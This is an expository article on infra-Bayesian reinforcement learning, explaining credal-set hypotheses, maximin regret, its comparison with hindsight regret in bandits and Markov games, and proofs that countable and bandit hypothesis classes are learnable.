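# Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agents

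## What is regret when a hypothesis leaves part of the world open?

Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a theory of agents that learn to act well in a world they can describe only in part. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy laid its foundations in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). In the standard theory, a hypothesis gives a probability for everything that might happen next. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may give only limits on those probabilities, and the agent judges each option by the worst case within the limits. Regret, the usual measure of how well an agent learns, therefore needs a new definition.

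### Agents, environments and ordinary regret

In each round of reinforcement learning, an agent takes an *action* and receives an *observation*, and a reward function assigns the pair a number, here between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that takes the history and returns the agent's next action, or a probability for each action. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation from the history and the current action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history, and therefore the expected total reward.

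The simplest case is the *bandit*, named after the slot machine. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) describes a bird with three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird can't see. The bird will waste some steps on worse levers while it learns which is best. Its *regret* is how many fewer seeds it can expect to collect than a bird that knew the probabilities and always stepped on the best lever. If the best lever releases one seed 70 percent of the time, the informed bird can expect 700 seeds over 1,000 rounds. If the learning bird can expect 640, its regret is 60.

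Some regret is unavoidable, so the theorems are about how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. Regret proportional to T means the agent goes on losing at the same rate forever. Regret that grows like √T is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the loss per round keeps shrinking towards zero. (Some versions of the theory also discount later rewards, which changes the bookkeeping.)

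Most of the classical guarantees rest on *realizability*, the assumption that the agent's class of hypotheses contains a correct and complete description of the environment. This is implausible for an agent smaller than its world. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out that an exact description of the real world in terms of states and transitions would need an astronomical number of states, and that the physical world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. Realizability is even harder to justify when the environment contains other agents. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) imagine Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to the class, and then at least one of the two faces an opponent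 that none of their hypotheses describes.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, makes the more general claim that no agent can hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. A reader of the post objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose a hidden function returns either the size of a graph's largest clique (a group of points all joined to each other) or the size of its largest independent set (a group of points with no joins between them). Both are hard to compute, yet a learner who may choose the graph can tell which function it is by submitting one fully connected graph. The reply under the post was that the example is valid but such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, although it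 is a judgement about which classes people can build in practice and no theorem supports it.

A wrong hypothesis class is sometimes harmless. In Gelb's example, a learner assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and estimates it from past flips. If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best estimate in the class. If the coin instead gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the estimate never settles on anything useful. At the end of each long run, the learner assigns a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, and that side then doesn't appear again for longer than the whole history so far.

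### Hypotheses as constraints

An agent that can't learn the whole environment may still learn some property of it. The 2020 introduction gives the example of a bit sequence in which every other bit is 0. A learner could discover this and rely on it without a theory of the bits in between.

The theory represents such partial knowledge with *credal sets*. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, used when no single distribution can be justified. For example, if a slot machine pays either 1 or nothing, the distributions in which it pays with probability from 0.3 to 0.9 form a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each distribution represents one member's opinion. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. This is reasonable because someone who can't rule out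 either of two distributions can't rule out a coin toss between them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a worst member exists.

A Bayesian with a prior spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9 expects the machine to pay 0.6 on average and will prefer it to a sure 0.5. The credal set covers the same range but assigns no weights to the values in it, so it gives no basis for expecting 0.6.

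In the form that most of the regret bounds use, a *hypothesis* is a map M that assigns a credal set over observations to each action. M is a *true hypothesis* if, after every history and for every action, the actual distribution of the next observation lies in the set M assigns to that action. Appel and Kosoy's first illustration is a household robot. A hypothesis can use fixed probabilities to describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly accurately, but can only give a set of distributions for the behavior of the people around the robot. Their behavior may also depend on how the robot has treated them before.

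Some form of realizability is still assumed because, as Kosoy and Pathak say, the class must contain a true hypothesis. But this hypothesis can be a constraint on the world, and a true constraint is much easier to find than a complete true description.

The choice within the credal set belongs to *nature*, an imagined opponent that may pick any distribution the true hypothesis allows. (Some sources call it Murphy, after the law.) The agent values an action by its worst-case expected reward,

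$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)],$$

where r is the reward function and μ runs over the distributions that M allows after action a. The highest of these numbers over all actions is the *maximin value* of M.

A betting example from Gelb shows what the rule does. Two yes-no questions each have an even chance of "yes". A gambler may bet on an answer or decline, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask, and can foresee both the true answers and the gambler's. Bob, a Bayesian who takes the questions to be independent of his bets, values the bet at 5 cents and accepts. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega asks him one that he gets wrong. His real expectation is ¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1, a loss of about 48 cents a round. Ingrid's belief is a credal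 set that leaves open how Omega's choice relates to the answers. Whichever answer she might bet on, some distribution in the set gives the bet a negative expected value, and refusing is worth exactly zero, so she refuses. A Bayesian whose prior included Omega's trick would refuse too, but Bob would then need a model of something that predicts him better than he predicts it. Ingrid doesn't need such a model, because her credal set already allows for Omega's trick without specifying how Omega chooses.

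### The definition of maximin regret

Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment. Under a hypothesis that leaves part of the environment open, even an agent who knew the hypothesis perfectly could not find that policy. Appel and Kosoy therefore compare the learner with an agent who knows M but not what nature will do. (Rival benchmarks exist, and the case for this one needs an argument of its own.) For a learning policy π, a hypothesis M and T rounds, the *maximin regret* is

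$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \models M}\left( T \cdot \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, o_t)\right]\right).$$

Here θ is an environment, and θ ⊨ M means that θ obeys M. The first term in the brackets is the maximin value times the number of rounds, and the second is the learner's expected total reward in θ. The outer maximum picks the environment in which the learner falls furthest short.

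T times the maximin value is the most an informed agent could guarantee. It could guarantee this much by repeating the action with the best worst case, since no round would then have an expected reward below the maximin value, whatever nature did. It could not guarantee more, because nature could answer every action with the worst distribution for that action. Randomizing would not help, because in Kosoy and Pathak's description of the game, nature chooses after seeing the action. In rock-paper-scissors, a random choice protects a player because the opponent has to commit at the same moment. Since nature can hold any agent to T times the maximin value or less, maximin regret is never negative, even though the quantity in the brackets can be negative in a given environment.

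The formula doesn't require nature to repeat itself, and Appel and Kosoy explicitly allow its behaviour to change over time and to depend on what has happened before. An action can give good results for a thousand rounds and bad ones from then on, or its results can change once the agent seems to have settled on something. The only restriction is that each distribution must lie in the credal set for the action taken. Data can therefore reveal which constraints hold but not how nature will behave within them, whereas in ordinary statistics more data about a lever always tells you more about its next payout.

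The learner doesn't know which M is true. It has only a class of candidates $\mathcal{H}$, and the goal is a single policy whose maximin regret is small for every member of $\mathcal{H}$. Roughly speaking, the class is learnable if the average regret per round can be driven to zero in this way.

The formula covers multi-step tasks as well as bandits. Appel and Kosoy treat a complete policy for an episode of many steps as one "action" and everything that happens in the episode as one "observation", so T counts episodes.

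### A two-armed example

Arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, which nature may change every round. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The worst-case expected reward is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the maximin value is 0.5. The table gives the expected shortfall per round against the maximin value, for three ways of playing and two ways nature might behave. A negative number means the agent's expected reward is above the maximin value.

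| How the agent plays | Nature sets A to 0.3 | Nature sets A to 0.9 | Maximin regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| A or B on a fair coin toss | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always plays A has a maximin regret of 0.2T, since nature can keep A's reward at 0.3 in every round. If nature sets A's reward to 0.9 instead, the same agent finishes far above the benchmark. An agent that always plays B has no maximin regret, but it doesn't benefit when A's reward is high.

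Some readers will find that last row perverse. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) ran a close relative of this example, in which one arm gives a reward with probability 0.3 to 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4 to 0.8. Their agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4, and would not switch even if the first arm consistently did better. They defend this as correct because whatever sets the probabilities might be making the first arm look attractive in order to cut its reward once the agent switches. They measure regret against the best policy for the true environment, so the agent's regret can grow in proportion to T. By the maximin standard, the same behaviour has zero regret.

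Early gains also soften the threat of a bait and switch, because regret adds up over all rounds. Suppose nature holds A at 0.9 for 100 rounds and the agent plays A throughout. Its expected reward is 90, against a benchmark of 50. If nature then drops A to 0.3, the agent loses 0.2 a round against the benchmark, so it would have to keep playing A for 200 more rounds to lose its surplus of 40.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, so a learner can do better than the table suggests. Suppose the class also contains a second hypothesis, on which A pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If A in fact always pays with probability 0.7, both hypotheses are true. The first has a maximin value of 0.5 and the second of 0.6, so an agent with low regret on both must earn at least nearly 0.6 a round. Appel and Kosoy state that, in general, a policy with low regret on the whole class earns on average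 at least about the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses. A hypothesis that allows any payout from any arm is always true, but its maximin value is zero, so low regret on it guarantees the agent nothing. The agent's guarantee therefore depends on how tightly the true hypotheses in its class constrain the payouts.

### The names, and the more general theory

The terminology has changed over time. Kosoy and Pathak trace the term "credal set" to Isaac Levi and credit Peter Walley with the general theory of *imprecise probability* based on such sets. The 2020 introduction added the prefix "infra" to standard terms, so an infradistribution is the analogue of a probability distribution. Kosoy's master's thesis has "imprecise" in its title, as she explains in *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024), a post about the thesis. She kept the word for *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025),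 where each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. Appel and Kosoy then switched to *robust* in a later paper, a word already used for decision processes with set-valued transition rules. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), their announcement of that paper, uses "robust" and "infra-Bayesian" for the same setting. Hypotheses are also called models, laws and belief functions.

A hypothesis made of plain credal sets is *crisp*. A general infradistribution also gives each distribution in the set a scale, which multiplies its expected reward, and an offset, which is added to the result. Nearly all the learning results use crisp hypotheses.

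The extra numbers are used for updating on evidence, as an example from the 2020 introduction shows. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, and when the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the agent plans to say "tails" when it sees tails. Before the toss, the best plan for heads is also to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5 overall, while saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25. Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent keeps both environments but forgets the branch that didn't happen, each answer has a worst case of 0, so it no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". The offset stores the reward each environment would have given on the other branch, weighted by the chance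 of tails (0.5 in one and 0.25 in the other). With those amounts added back, "tails" again has the better worst case. The scale similarly records how probable each distribution made the evidence.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, from Gelb's series of introductory posts, presents a newer version of the general theory, in which probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing probability represents logical contradictions, such as an agent doing what a perfect predictor foresaw it would not do. In 2024 Kosoy described extending her bandit results beyond the crisp case as an open question.

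## Why compare the agent with a worst-case value?

Some ways of scoring a learner are more demanding than maximin regret. For example, suppose a courier takes either a tunnel or a bridge every weekday, and earns 1 if the parcels arrive on time. The probability of arriving on time is 0.6 by the tunnel. By the bridge it is 0.9 from Monday to Thursday and 0.4 on Fridays, when a street market blocks the approach. Suppose also that the courier's hypothesis gives the tunnel a probability of exactly 0.6 but allows any probability from 0.2 to 1 for the bridge.

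| Benchmark | Choice that achieves it | Expected reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the known environment | Bridge, but tunnel on Fridays | 0.84 |
| Best fixed action in hindsight | Bridge every day | 0.80 |
| Maximin value | Tunnel every day | 0.60 |

Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment. If each arm of a bandit keeps the same reward distribution forever, that policy repeats one arm, which is also the best fixed action in hindsight. If rewards can change from round to round, the best policy can differ from the best fixed action, and any learner may be unable to match it. Suppose someone tossed a fair coin in advance for each day of the coming year to decide which of two routes would be blocked. A courier who knew the results would always get through, while any other courier would get through half the time on average, however much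 they had learned from the past.

The theory of *adversarial bandits*, in which rewards can change arbitrarily, therefore settles for the best fixed action in hindsight. Let $g_t(a)$ be the expected reward that action a would have brought in round t, given the history up to then. The *hindsight regret* is

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\right].$$

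This keeps the history as it was and measures what a different choice would have earned in each round taken alone. It ignores the possibility that a year of bridge crossings would have changed the traffic. Kosoy objects that hindsight isn't well defined in her setting, because nature picks an outcome only for the arm the agent pulls. She is right about outcomes, but the formula uses only expected rewards, and an environment still gives one for each unchosen arm because it is a rule that covers every possible action.

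### With finitely many arms, hindsight is enough

Take any true hypothesis M, and let a* be the arm with the best worst case under M. Its expected reward never falls below the maximin value, so adding up the rounds gives

$$T \cdot \max_a f^M(a) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(a^*)\right] \le \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(a)\right].$$

The maximin benchmark is therefore never higher than the hindsight benchmark, so any bound on hindsight regret also bounds maximin regret. A bound on maximin regret does not necessarily bound hindsight regret, as the example of the courier who always takes the tunnel shows.

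The standard algorithm for adversarial bandits is *Exp3*. It keeps a running score for each arm and picks arms at random, favouring those with high scores. When an arm gives a reward, Exp3 divides the reward by the probability with which it picked that arm, to compensate for the rounds in which it picked others. With n arms, the best possible hindsight regret is of order √(nT), according to Kosoy's master's thesis, and Exp3 comes within a logarithmic factor of this. It doesn't need a hypothesis class. The courier could run it on the two routes and earn nearly 0.8 a day in the long run, well above the 0.6 that the hypothesis guarantees.

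In adversarial bandit theory, nature fixes the reward of every arm before the agent chooses, whereas here nature moves after seeing the action. But the environment assigns a distribution to each arm after each history, so nature could instead draw an outcome for every arm at the start of the round and show the agent only the outcome of the arm it picks. The agent's experience has the same probabilities either way.

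The link between hindsight regret and worst-case values is familiar in game theory, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses bandit algorithms to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem. In *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020) studied an agent that repeatedly plays a game with an unknown table of payoffs. They measured regret against the value of the game, which is the most a player who knew the table could guarantee. Their optimistic algorithm uses a high but plausible estimate for each uncertain payoff. It outperformed Exp3 in experiments on random games, but Kosoy points out that its proven bound is no better than Exp3's.

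They also showed that *Thompson sampling*, a popular Bayesian method, can fail even by this standard. The method draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. In their example, the agent plays left or right and the opponent plays top or bottom. Against bottom, left gives a reward of 0 and right gives −1. Against top, right gives 0 and left gives either 1 or −1, which the agent considers equally likely. The true reward for left against top is 1, so playing left guarantees at least 0. The opponent always plays bottom, so the agent never learns that reward. In half the rounds it draws the wrong hypothesis, under which the best plan is to toss a fair coin between left and right. It therefore gets −1 in a quarter of all rounds on average, however long it plays.

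### Where hindsight asks too much

A bound of √(nT) is useless when there are more arms than rounds. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the durations of a city's traffic lights each day. Since a duration can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many arms. Adversarial bandit theory can handle this only if the reward depends on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. That assumption may fail here, since drivers might abruptly change their habits when a red light gets longer than some threshold.

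Unpredictable traffic can still obey regular constraints. In a toy version of the example, residents make a fixed expected number of leisure trips but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. A hypothesis can specify the expected total and leave the split to nature. Kosoy's regret bound for problems of this kind grows like √T and doesn't depend on the number of arms. Exp3 has no comparable bound here, so the new theory is needed in this case.

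Worlds with states are harder to handle, even when everything is finite. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a *robust MDP*, they determine only a credal set, from which nature picks the probabilities. Exp3 still applies if one treats each complete policy for an episode as an arm, but the number of arms grows exponentially with the number of situations. An agent with two actions in each of 20 situations has about a million deterministic policies, which makes √(nT) about 1,000 × √T.

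No cleverer algorithm can avoid this in general. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved it for Markov games, which are MDPs where an opponent also influences rewards and transitions. (A robust MDP is such a game with nature as the opponent.) The agent in their setting can't see the opponent's actions. For episodes of H steps, they constructed a game in which every algorithm has a worst-case hindsight regret of at least order

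$$\min\left(\sqrt{2^H T},\; T\right).$$

The loss per episode therefore doesn't start to shrink until T is of order 2^H, which is about a billion episodes for 30 steps. This happens even though the game is small, with at most two states per step and at most two actions for the agent.

The construction works like a combination lock. At each step the agent is in a state labelled 0 or 1 and picks action 0 or 1. One state is good and the other is bad, but the agent can't tell which. A hidden combination specifies, for each step, whether to pick the action with the same label as the state or the other one. An agent that follows the combination in a good state moves on to the next good state. After one mistake, it goes through bad states until the end of the episode. The agent gets a reward only at the last step, with an expected value of ½ + ε in the good state and ½ − ε in the bad one. The combination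 never changes, but in every episode new coin tosses decide which label is good at each step.

The labels the agent sees therefore look like coin tosses whatever it does. It can learn about the combination only from the final reward, which is higher on average only if every action was right. Finding the combination is as hard as finding the best of 2^H arms. The opening move puts the agent in the good or the bad state with equal probability, so a policy that follows the combination earns ½ on average, and a policy that makes any mistake earns ½ − ε. Following the combination is the best fixed policy in hindsight, so the benchmark is ½ per episode.

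The maximin value of the same game is lower. Tian and colleagues built the lock into a game by giving the opponent enough actions to send the agent to either next state, whatever the agent does. Nature can always steer the agent to the bad final state, so the maximin value is ½ − ε. Every policy earns at least that much, so no policy has any maximin regret. The lock's combination depends on how nature happens to behave within its constraints, so knowing the constraints perfectly wouldn't reveal it. Appel and Kosoy give this lower bound as their reason for not using hindsight regret. Tian and colleagues drew the same conclusion and found an algorithm whose regret against the game's value grows more slowly than T.

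In another example, from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), the hindsight benchmark is high largely because of luck. In each episode the opponent tosses H coins and reveals them one at a time, and the agent earns 1 if it guesses the last one correctly before seeing it. No agent can expect to earn more than ½ per episode. But the best policy in hindsight can use the earlier tosses, and when the number of episodes T is small compared with 2^H, most episodes have a sequence of earlier tosses that occurs only once. A policy chosen afterwards can therefore match each of these sequences to the last coin that followed it. Such a policy averages at least ¾ per episode, so every learner has a regret of at least T/4 until T reaches 2^(H−2).

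### Is the maximin benchmark too easy?

In the lock game, any behavior meets the maximin benchmark, so meeting it is little evidence that the agent has learned. The courier can meet it by always taking the tunnel, even though nobody in the city is trying to trick anyone. Kosoy acknowledges that her notion of regret is weaker than the hindsight one, and describes this as a trade-off for making weaker assumptions.

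Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, point out another weakness: Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is lower than the usual value of a game, because they let nature respond to the agent's current action. For example, if an agent earns 1 for matching its opponent's coin and 0 otherwise, the benchmark is 0, because the opponent can see the agent's coin before choosing. The usual value, with both coins shown at once, is ½. The theory can recover this value by treating each way of randomizing as a separate action, so that nature responds to the probabilities and not the outcome, but the agent then has infinitely many actions.

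The best reply to the charge of weakness is that several hypotheses can be true at once, as in the two-armed example. If a policy's maximin regret over T rounds is at most R on every member of the class, that bound applies to every true hypothesis, including the one with the highest maximin value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\right] \ge T \cdot \max_{M \in \mathcal{H}:\, \theta \models M}\ \max_a f^M(a) - R.$$

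The agent doesn't have to work out which hypotheses are true.

Suppose each of the courier's actions is a plan for a whole week, and three hypotheses all assign 0.6 to the tunnel.

| Probability that the bridge is on time | True? | Maximin value per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 on any day | Yes | 0.60 |
| At least 0.7 on any day | No, because of Fridays | 0.70 |
| At least 0.9 from Monday to Thursday, 0.2 to 1 on Fridays | Yes | 0.84 |

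If the class contains only the hypotheses in the top two rows, the guarantee is 0.6 and the courier can stay in the tunnel. If the hypothesis in the bottom row is added, a policy with low regret on the whole class must average nearly 0.84, so the courier has to discover the weekly pattern. Exp3 run on the 32 possible weekly plans would do this. The new guarantee is higher than the 0.80 of the best single route in hindsight, even though the added hypothesis barely constrains Fridays.

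The argument also works in worlds with states. Liu and colleagues observe that an ordinary MDP is a game whose second player has only one action. If an opponent never changes its policy, then a hypothesis with no opponent is also true, and its maximin value is the most any agent could earn against that opponent. A regret bound that holds for every game of a given size also holds for this game with a single opponent action.

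For opponents that do change, Liu and colleagues propose the *empirical Nash value*, which is the value of a game in which the opponent can use at each state only the policies it actually used there. If each of the courier's days is a separate episode, this value is 0.9 if the market never takes place and 0.6 if it takes place even once. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order √T against this benchmark for arbitrary opponents. The algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of states.

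The reply doesn't help when no true hypothesis in the class is tight enough. A single Monday on which the bridge's probability fell to 0.85 would make the 0.84 hypothesis false. The formal guarantee would then drop back to 0.6, although the bridge would be hardly any worse as a route. One could add hypotheses that allow for such exceptions, but a larger class can be harder to learn. The combination lock shows how severe this trade-off can be. If the class leaves out the combination, the guarantee is only ½ − ε, which every policy earns anyway. If the class has a separate hypothesis for each combination, each with a maximin value of ½, the agent again needs about 2^H episodes to learn which one is true.

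## Which classes of hypotheses can be learned in the long run?

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if an agent can eventually learn it, however long that takes. For example, the class of 30-step combination locks is learnable because an agent will always find the combination, though it may need about a billion episodes. Some other classes can't be learned in any amount of time.

### The definition

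The lock game restarts after every episode. An agent that lives one long life gets no restarts, and the theory usually gives it discounted rewards. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1, and a reward that arrives t rounds from now counts γ^t times its face value. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent. For γ = 0.9999 it is 10,000. Multiplying the discounted total by 1−γ keeps it between 0 and 1, so the value that a policy π guarantees under a hypothesis M is

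$$V_\gamma(\pi, M) = \min_{\theta \models M} \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where r_t is the reward in round t. The normalised regret is the gap to the best guarantee available to an agent who knew M:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi, M) = \max_{\pi'} V_\gamma(\pi', M) - V_\gamma(\pi, M).$$

This is maximin regret again, expressed as a loss per round. A class $\mathcal{H}$ is *learnable* if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that

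$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma, M) = 0 \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{H}.$$

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls the classical version of this property "non-anytime" learnability because the agent may choose its policy for a particular effective horizon.

The limit applies to each hypothesis separately, and some may take far longer than others to reach it. Suppose a farmer earns 0.5 a day from a dry field. A day spent digging a well earns nothing, but once the well reaches water, the field earns 1 a day. There is one hypothesis for each number of days the digging might take, and one more in which there is no water. Suppose also that a farmer with an effective horizon of N days digs for √N days, then gives up if the well hasn't reached water.

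| Hypothesis | Regret when N = 10,000 (dig up to 100 days) | Regret when N = 1,000,000 (dig up to 1,000 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Water after 50 days | 0 | 0 |
| Water after 300 days | 0.475 | 0 |
| No water | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The regret eventually goes to zero in every row, and at every depth not shown, so the class is learnable. But at any given horizon, no policy has low regret on all of the hypotheses at once. Some wells need slightly more digging than the farmer is willing to do, and the regret on those is still close to one half. Digging for a large part of the horizon doesn't solve this, because the regret would then be high if there were no water.

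### From finite classes to countable ones

A class of hypotheses is countable if its members can be listed as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Such a class is learnable if each of its finite subsets is learnable.

Suppose every finite subset is learnable. Then for each n, some family of policies learns the first n hypotheses on the list. Beyond some effective horizon N_n, this family has regret below 1/n on each of them. We can choose the N_n so that they increase without limit. An agent whose effective horizon lies between N_n and N_{n+1} then uses the family for the first n hypotheses.

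Suppose we want regret below 0.01 on the seventh hypothesis. Once the effective horizon passes N₁₀₀, the agent uses a family that covers at least the first 100 hypotheses, including the seventh, with regret below 1/100. The same reasoning works for any hypothesis and any target. Learning speeds differ because the agent doesn't account for the millionth hypothesis until its effective horizon reaches the millionth threshold.

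This proof doesn't depend on what the hypotheses are, so it applies both to ordinary environments and to hypotheses that only partly specify how the environment behaves.

### Policies that are optimal for a prior

Switching between families of policies is an awkward way to build an agent. A Bayesian would put a *prior* on the class, which is a weight ζ(M) for each hypothesis with the weights adding up to 1, and would then look for the policy that does best on average. The infra-Bayesian counterpart maximises

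$$\sum_{M \in \mathcal{H}} \zeta(M)\, V_\gamma(\pi, M).$$

The agent plans as if a lottery with these weights were going to pick the hypothesis, after which nature would do its worst within it. Since the best achievable value on each hypothesis doesn't depend on what the agent does, maximising this sum is the same as minimising the *average regret*,

$$\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_\gamma(\pi) = \sum_{M \in \mathcal{H}} \zeta(M)\, \mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi, M).$$

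A low average could in principle hide a disaster on one hypothesis. But regret is never negative, so good results elsewhere can't cancel a bad one, and the term for M alone can't exceed the whole sum. Dividing by the weight gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi, M) \le \frac{\overline{\mathrm{Reg}}_\gamma(\pi)}{\zeta(M)}.$$

If the average regret is 0.001 and a hypothesis has weight 0.01, the regret on that hypothesis is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If the average falls to 0.00001, the bound falls to 0.001.

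If a countable class is learnable, a policy that is optimal for a prior will learn it, as long as the prior gives every hypothesis a positive weight. Any family of policies that learns the class has regret that, averaged over the prior, goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For instance, to get the average below 0.01, we can pick finitely many hypotheses with a combined weight of at least 0.995. The others contribute at most 0.005, because normalised regret never exceeds 1. On the chosen hypotheses, the regret drops below 0.005 once γ is close enough to 1. The prior-optimal policy has the lowest average regret of any policy, so its average goes to zero too. Its regret on each hypothesis is at most this average divided by the hypothesis's weight, so that regret also goes to zero.

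This theorem already appears in Appel and Kosoy's 2020 posts, and Gelb wrote a more detailed proof in 2025. Gelb's introduction states the corresponding fact for ordinary environments, and the companion *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* proves it.

The prior has to give every hypothesis in the class positive weight, because a policy can do as badly as you like on a hypothesis with weight zero and still be optimal for the prior. This requires the class to be countable. At most 100 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.01 or more, at most 1,000 can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive weight.

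The theorem is about the limit, and the bound it rests on can be very weak before then. If the first hypothesis on a list has weight 1/2 and each later one has half the weight of the one before, the twentieth has a weight of about one in a million. An average regret of 0.001 then bounds the regret for that hypothesis by about 1,000, which is useless because regret can't be more than 1.

### Does a prior over hypotheses make sense?

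The agent assigns probabilities to the hypotheses, then assumes the worst about which environment it faces within a hypothesis, and each environment is itself probabilistic. A reader of Gelb's series found it strange to treat the choice of hypothesis as if it were random and then measure regret on that hypothesis by the worst case.

Kosoy answered that average regret and worst-case regret, both standard in the classical theory, are the obvious analogues for infra-Bayesian agents. If an agent's performance is its guaranteed value averaged over the prior, then average regret is what it loses by not knowing the true hypothesis in advance. She added that a prior is optional, and that her papers with Appel prove bounds that hold for every hypothesis in a class. A third option is to use a set of priors and assume the worst one applies. This gives average regret if the set contains a single prior,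 and worst-case regret if it contains every prior.

The reader agreed that this made sense. But an agent uses such hypotheses because it can't completely describe the truth, so the reader asked how the agent could justify assigning probabilities to them.

Kosoy answered that the class probably still contains a *coarsening* of the truth, meaning a correct but less detailed description. One could start with a prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours simple ones. This prior would be impossible to compute with, but one could replace each complete description with a coarser hypothesis that the agent can handle, and give that hypothesis the description's prior weight.

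She also offered a second interpretation, in which the weights needn't express beliefs. Instead, they let us require low regret on most hypotheses while being more lenient about complicated ones, which take longer to learn. Without some limit on complexity, it's usually impossible to bound the regret on every hypothesis by the same number, as with the farmer's wells. Dividing by ζ(M) sets how lenient the requirement is for each hypothesis.

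The second interpretation fits the theory better. Several hypotheses can be true at once, so their weights can't be probabilities of competing alternatives, the way a Bayesian's weights are. The proof works for any positive weights, and the choice of weights affects only how soon the agent learns each hypothesis.

### Every class of bandit hypotheses is learnable

These general facts don't show that any particular class is learnable. Bandits with finitely many arms are the easiest case. The bound for Exp3 already shows that they are learnable, since low hindsight regret implies low maximin regret, but a cruder rule makes it easier to see why nature gains nothing by deceiving the learner.

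The agent explores on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the arms in rotation. On all other rounds it pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. It explores on only about √T of the first T rounds, a share that shrinks as T grows, but it never stops trying any arm.

Let M be a true hypothesis with maximin value f*, and let a* be the arm that guarantees it. Nature can choose a different distribution each time the agent pulls a*, but the expected reward is always at least f*. A version of the law of large numbers applies even when each distribution may depend on the past. It implies that, for any ε > 0, the average reward of a* will almost certainly stay above f* − ε after enough pulls.

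From then on, whenever the agent isn't exploring, it picks an arm whose average reward so far is at least f* − ε, since otherwise it would have picked a*. So just before the last time the agent picked a given arm for its high average, that arm's earlier pulls had earned at least f* − ε on average. Summing over the arms covers every round except the exploratory ones, an initial period, and one last pull per arm. These exceptions make up a share of the T rounds that shrinks to zero as T grows, so the agent's average reward is at least about f* − ε in the long run.

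The same holds with discounting. A normalised discounted total is a weighted average of the agent's average rewards up to each round T, and when γ is close to 1, nearly all of the weight is on large T.

In the earlier bait and switch, the agent's surplus lasted for 200 rounds after nature lowered arm A's rewards. Ignoring exploration and chance, A's average also takes 200 rounds to fall to 0.5, the reward from arm B, so this agent switches to B just as its surplus runs out. To lure the agent back, nature would have to raise A's average again, which it can only do by giving real rewards. Nature can therefore take back the surplus it gave the agent as a lure, but little more.

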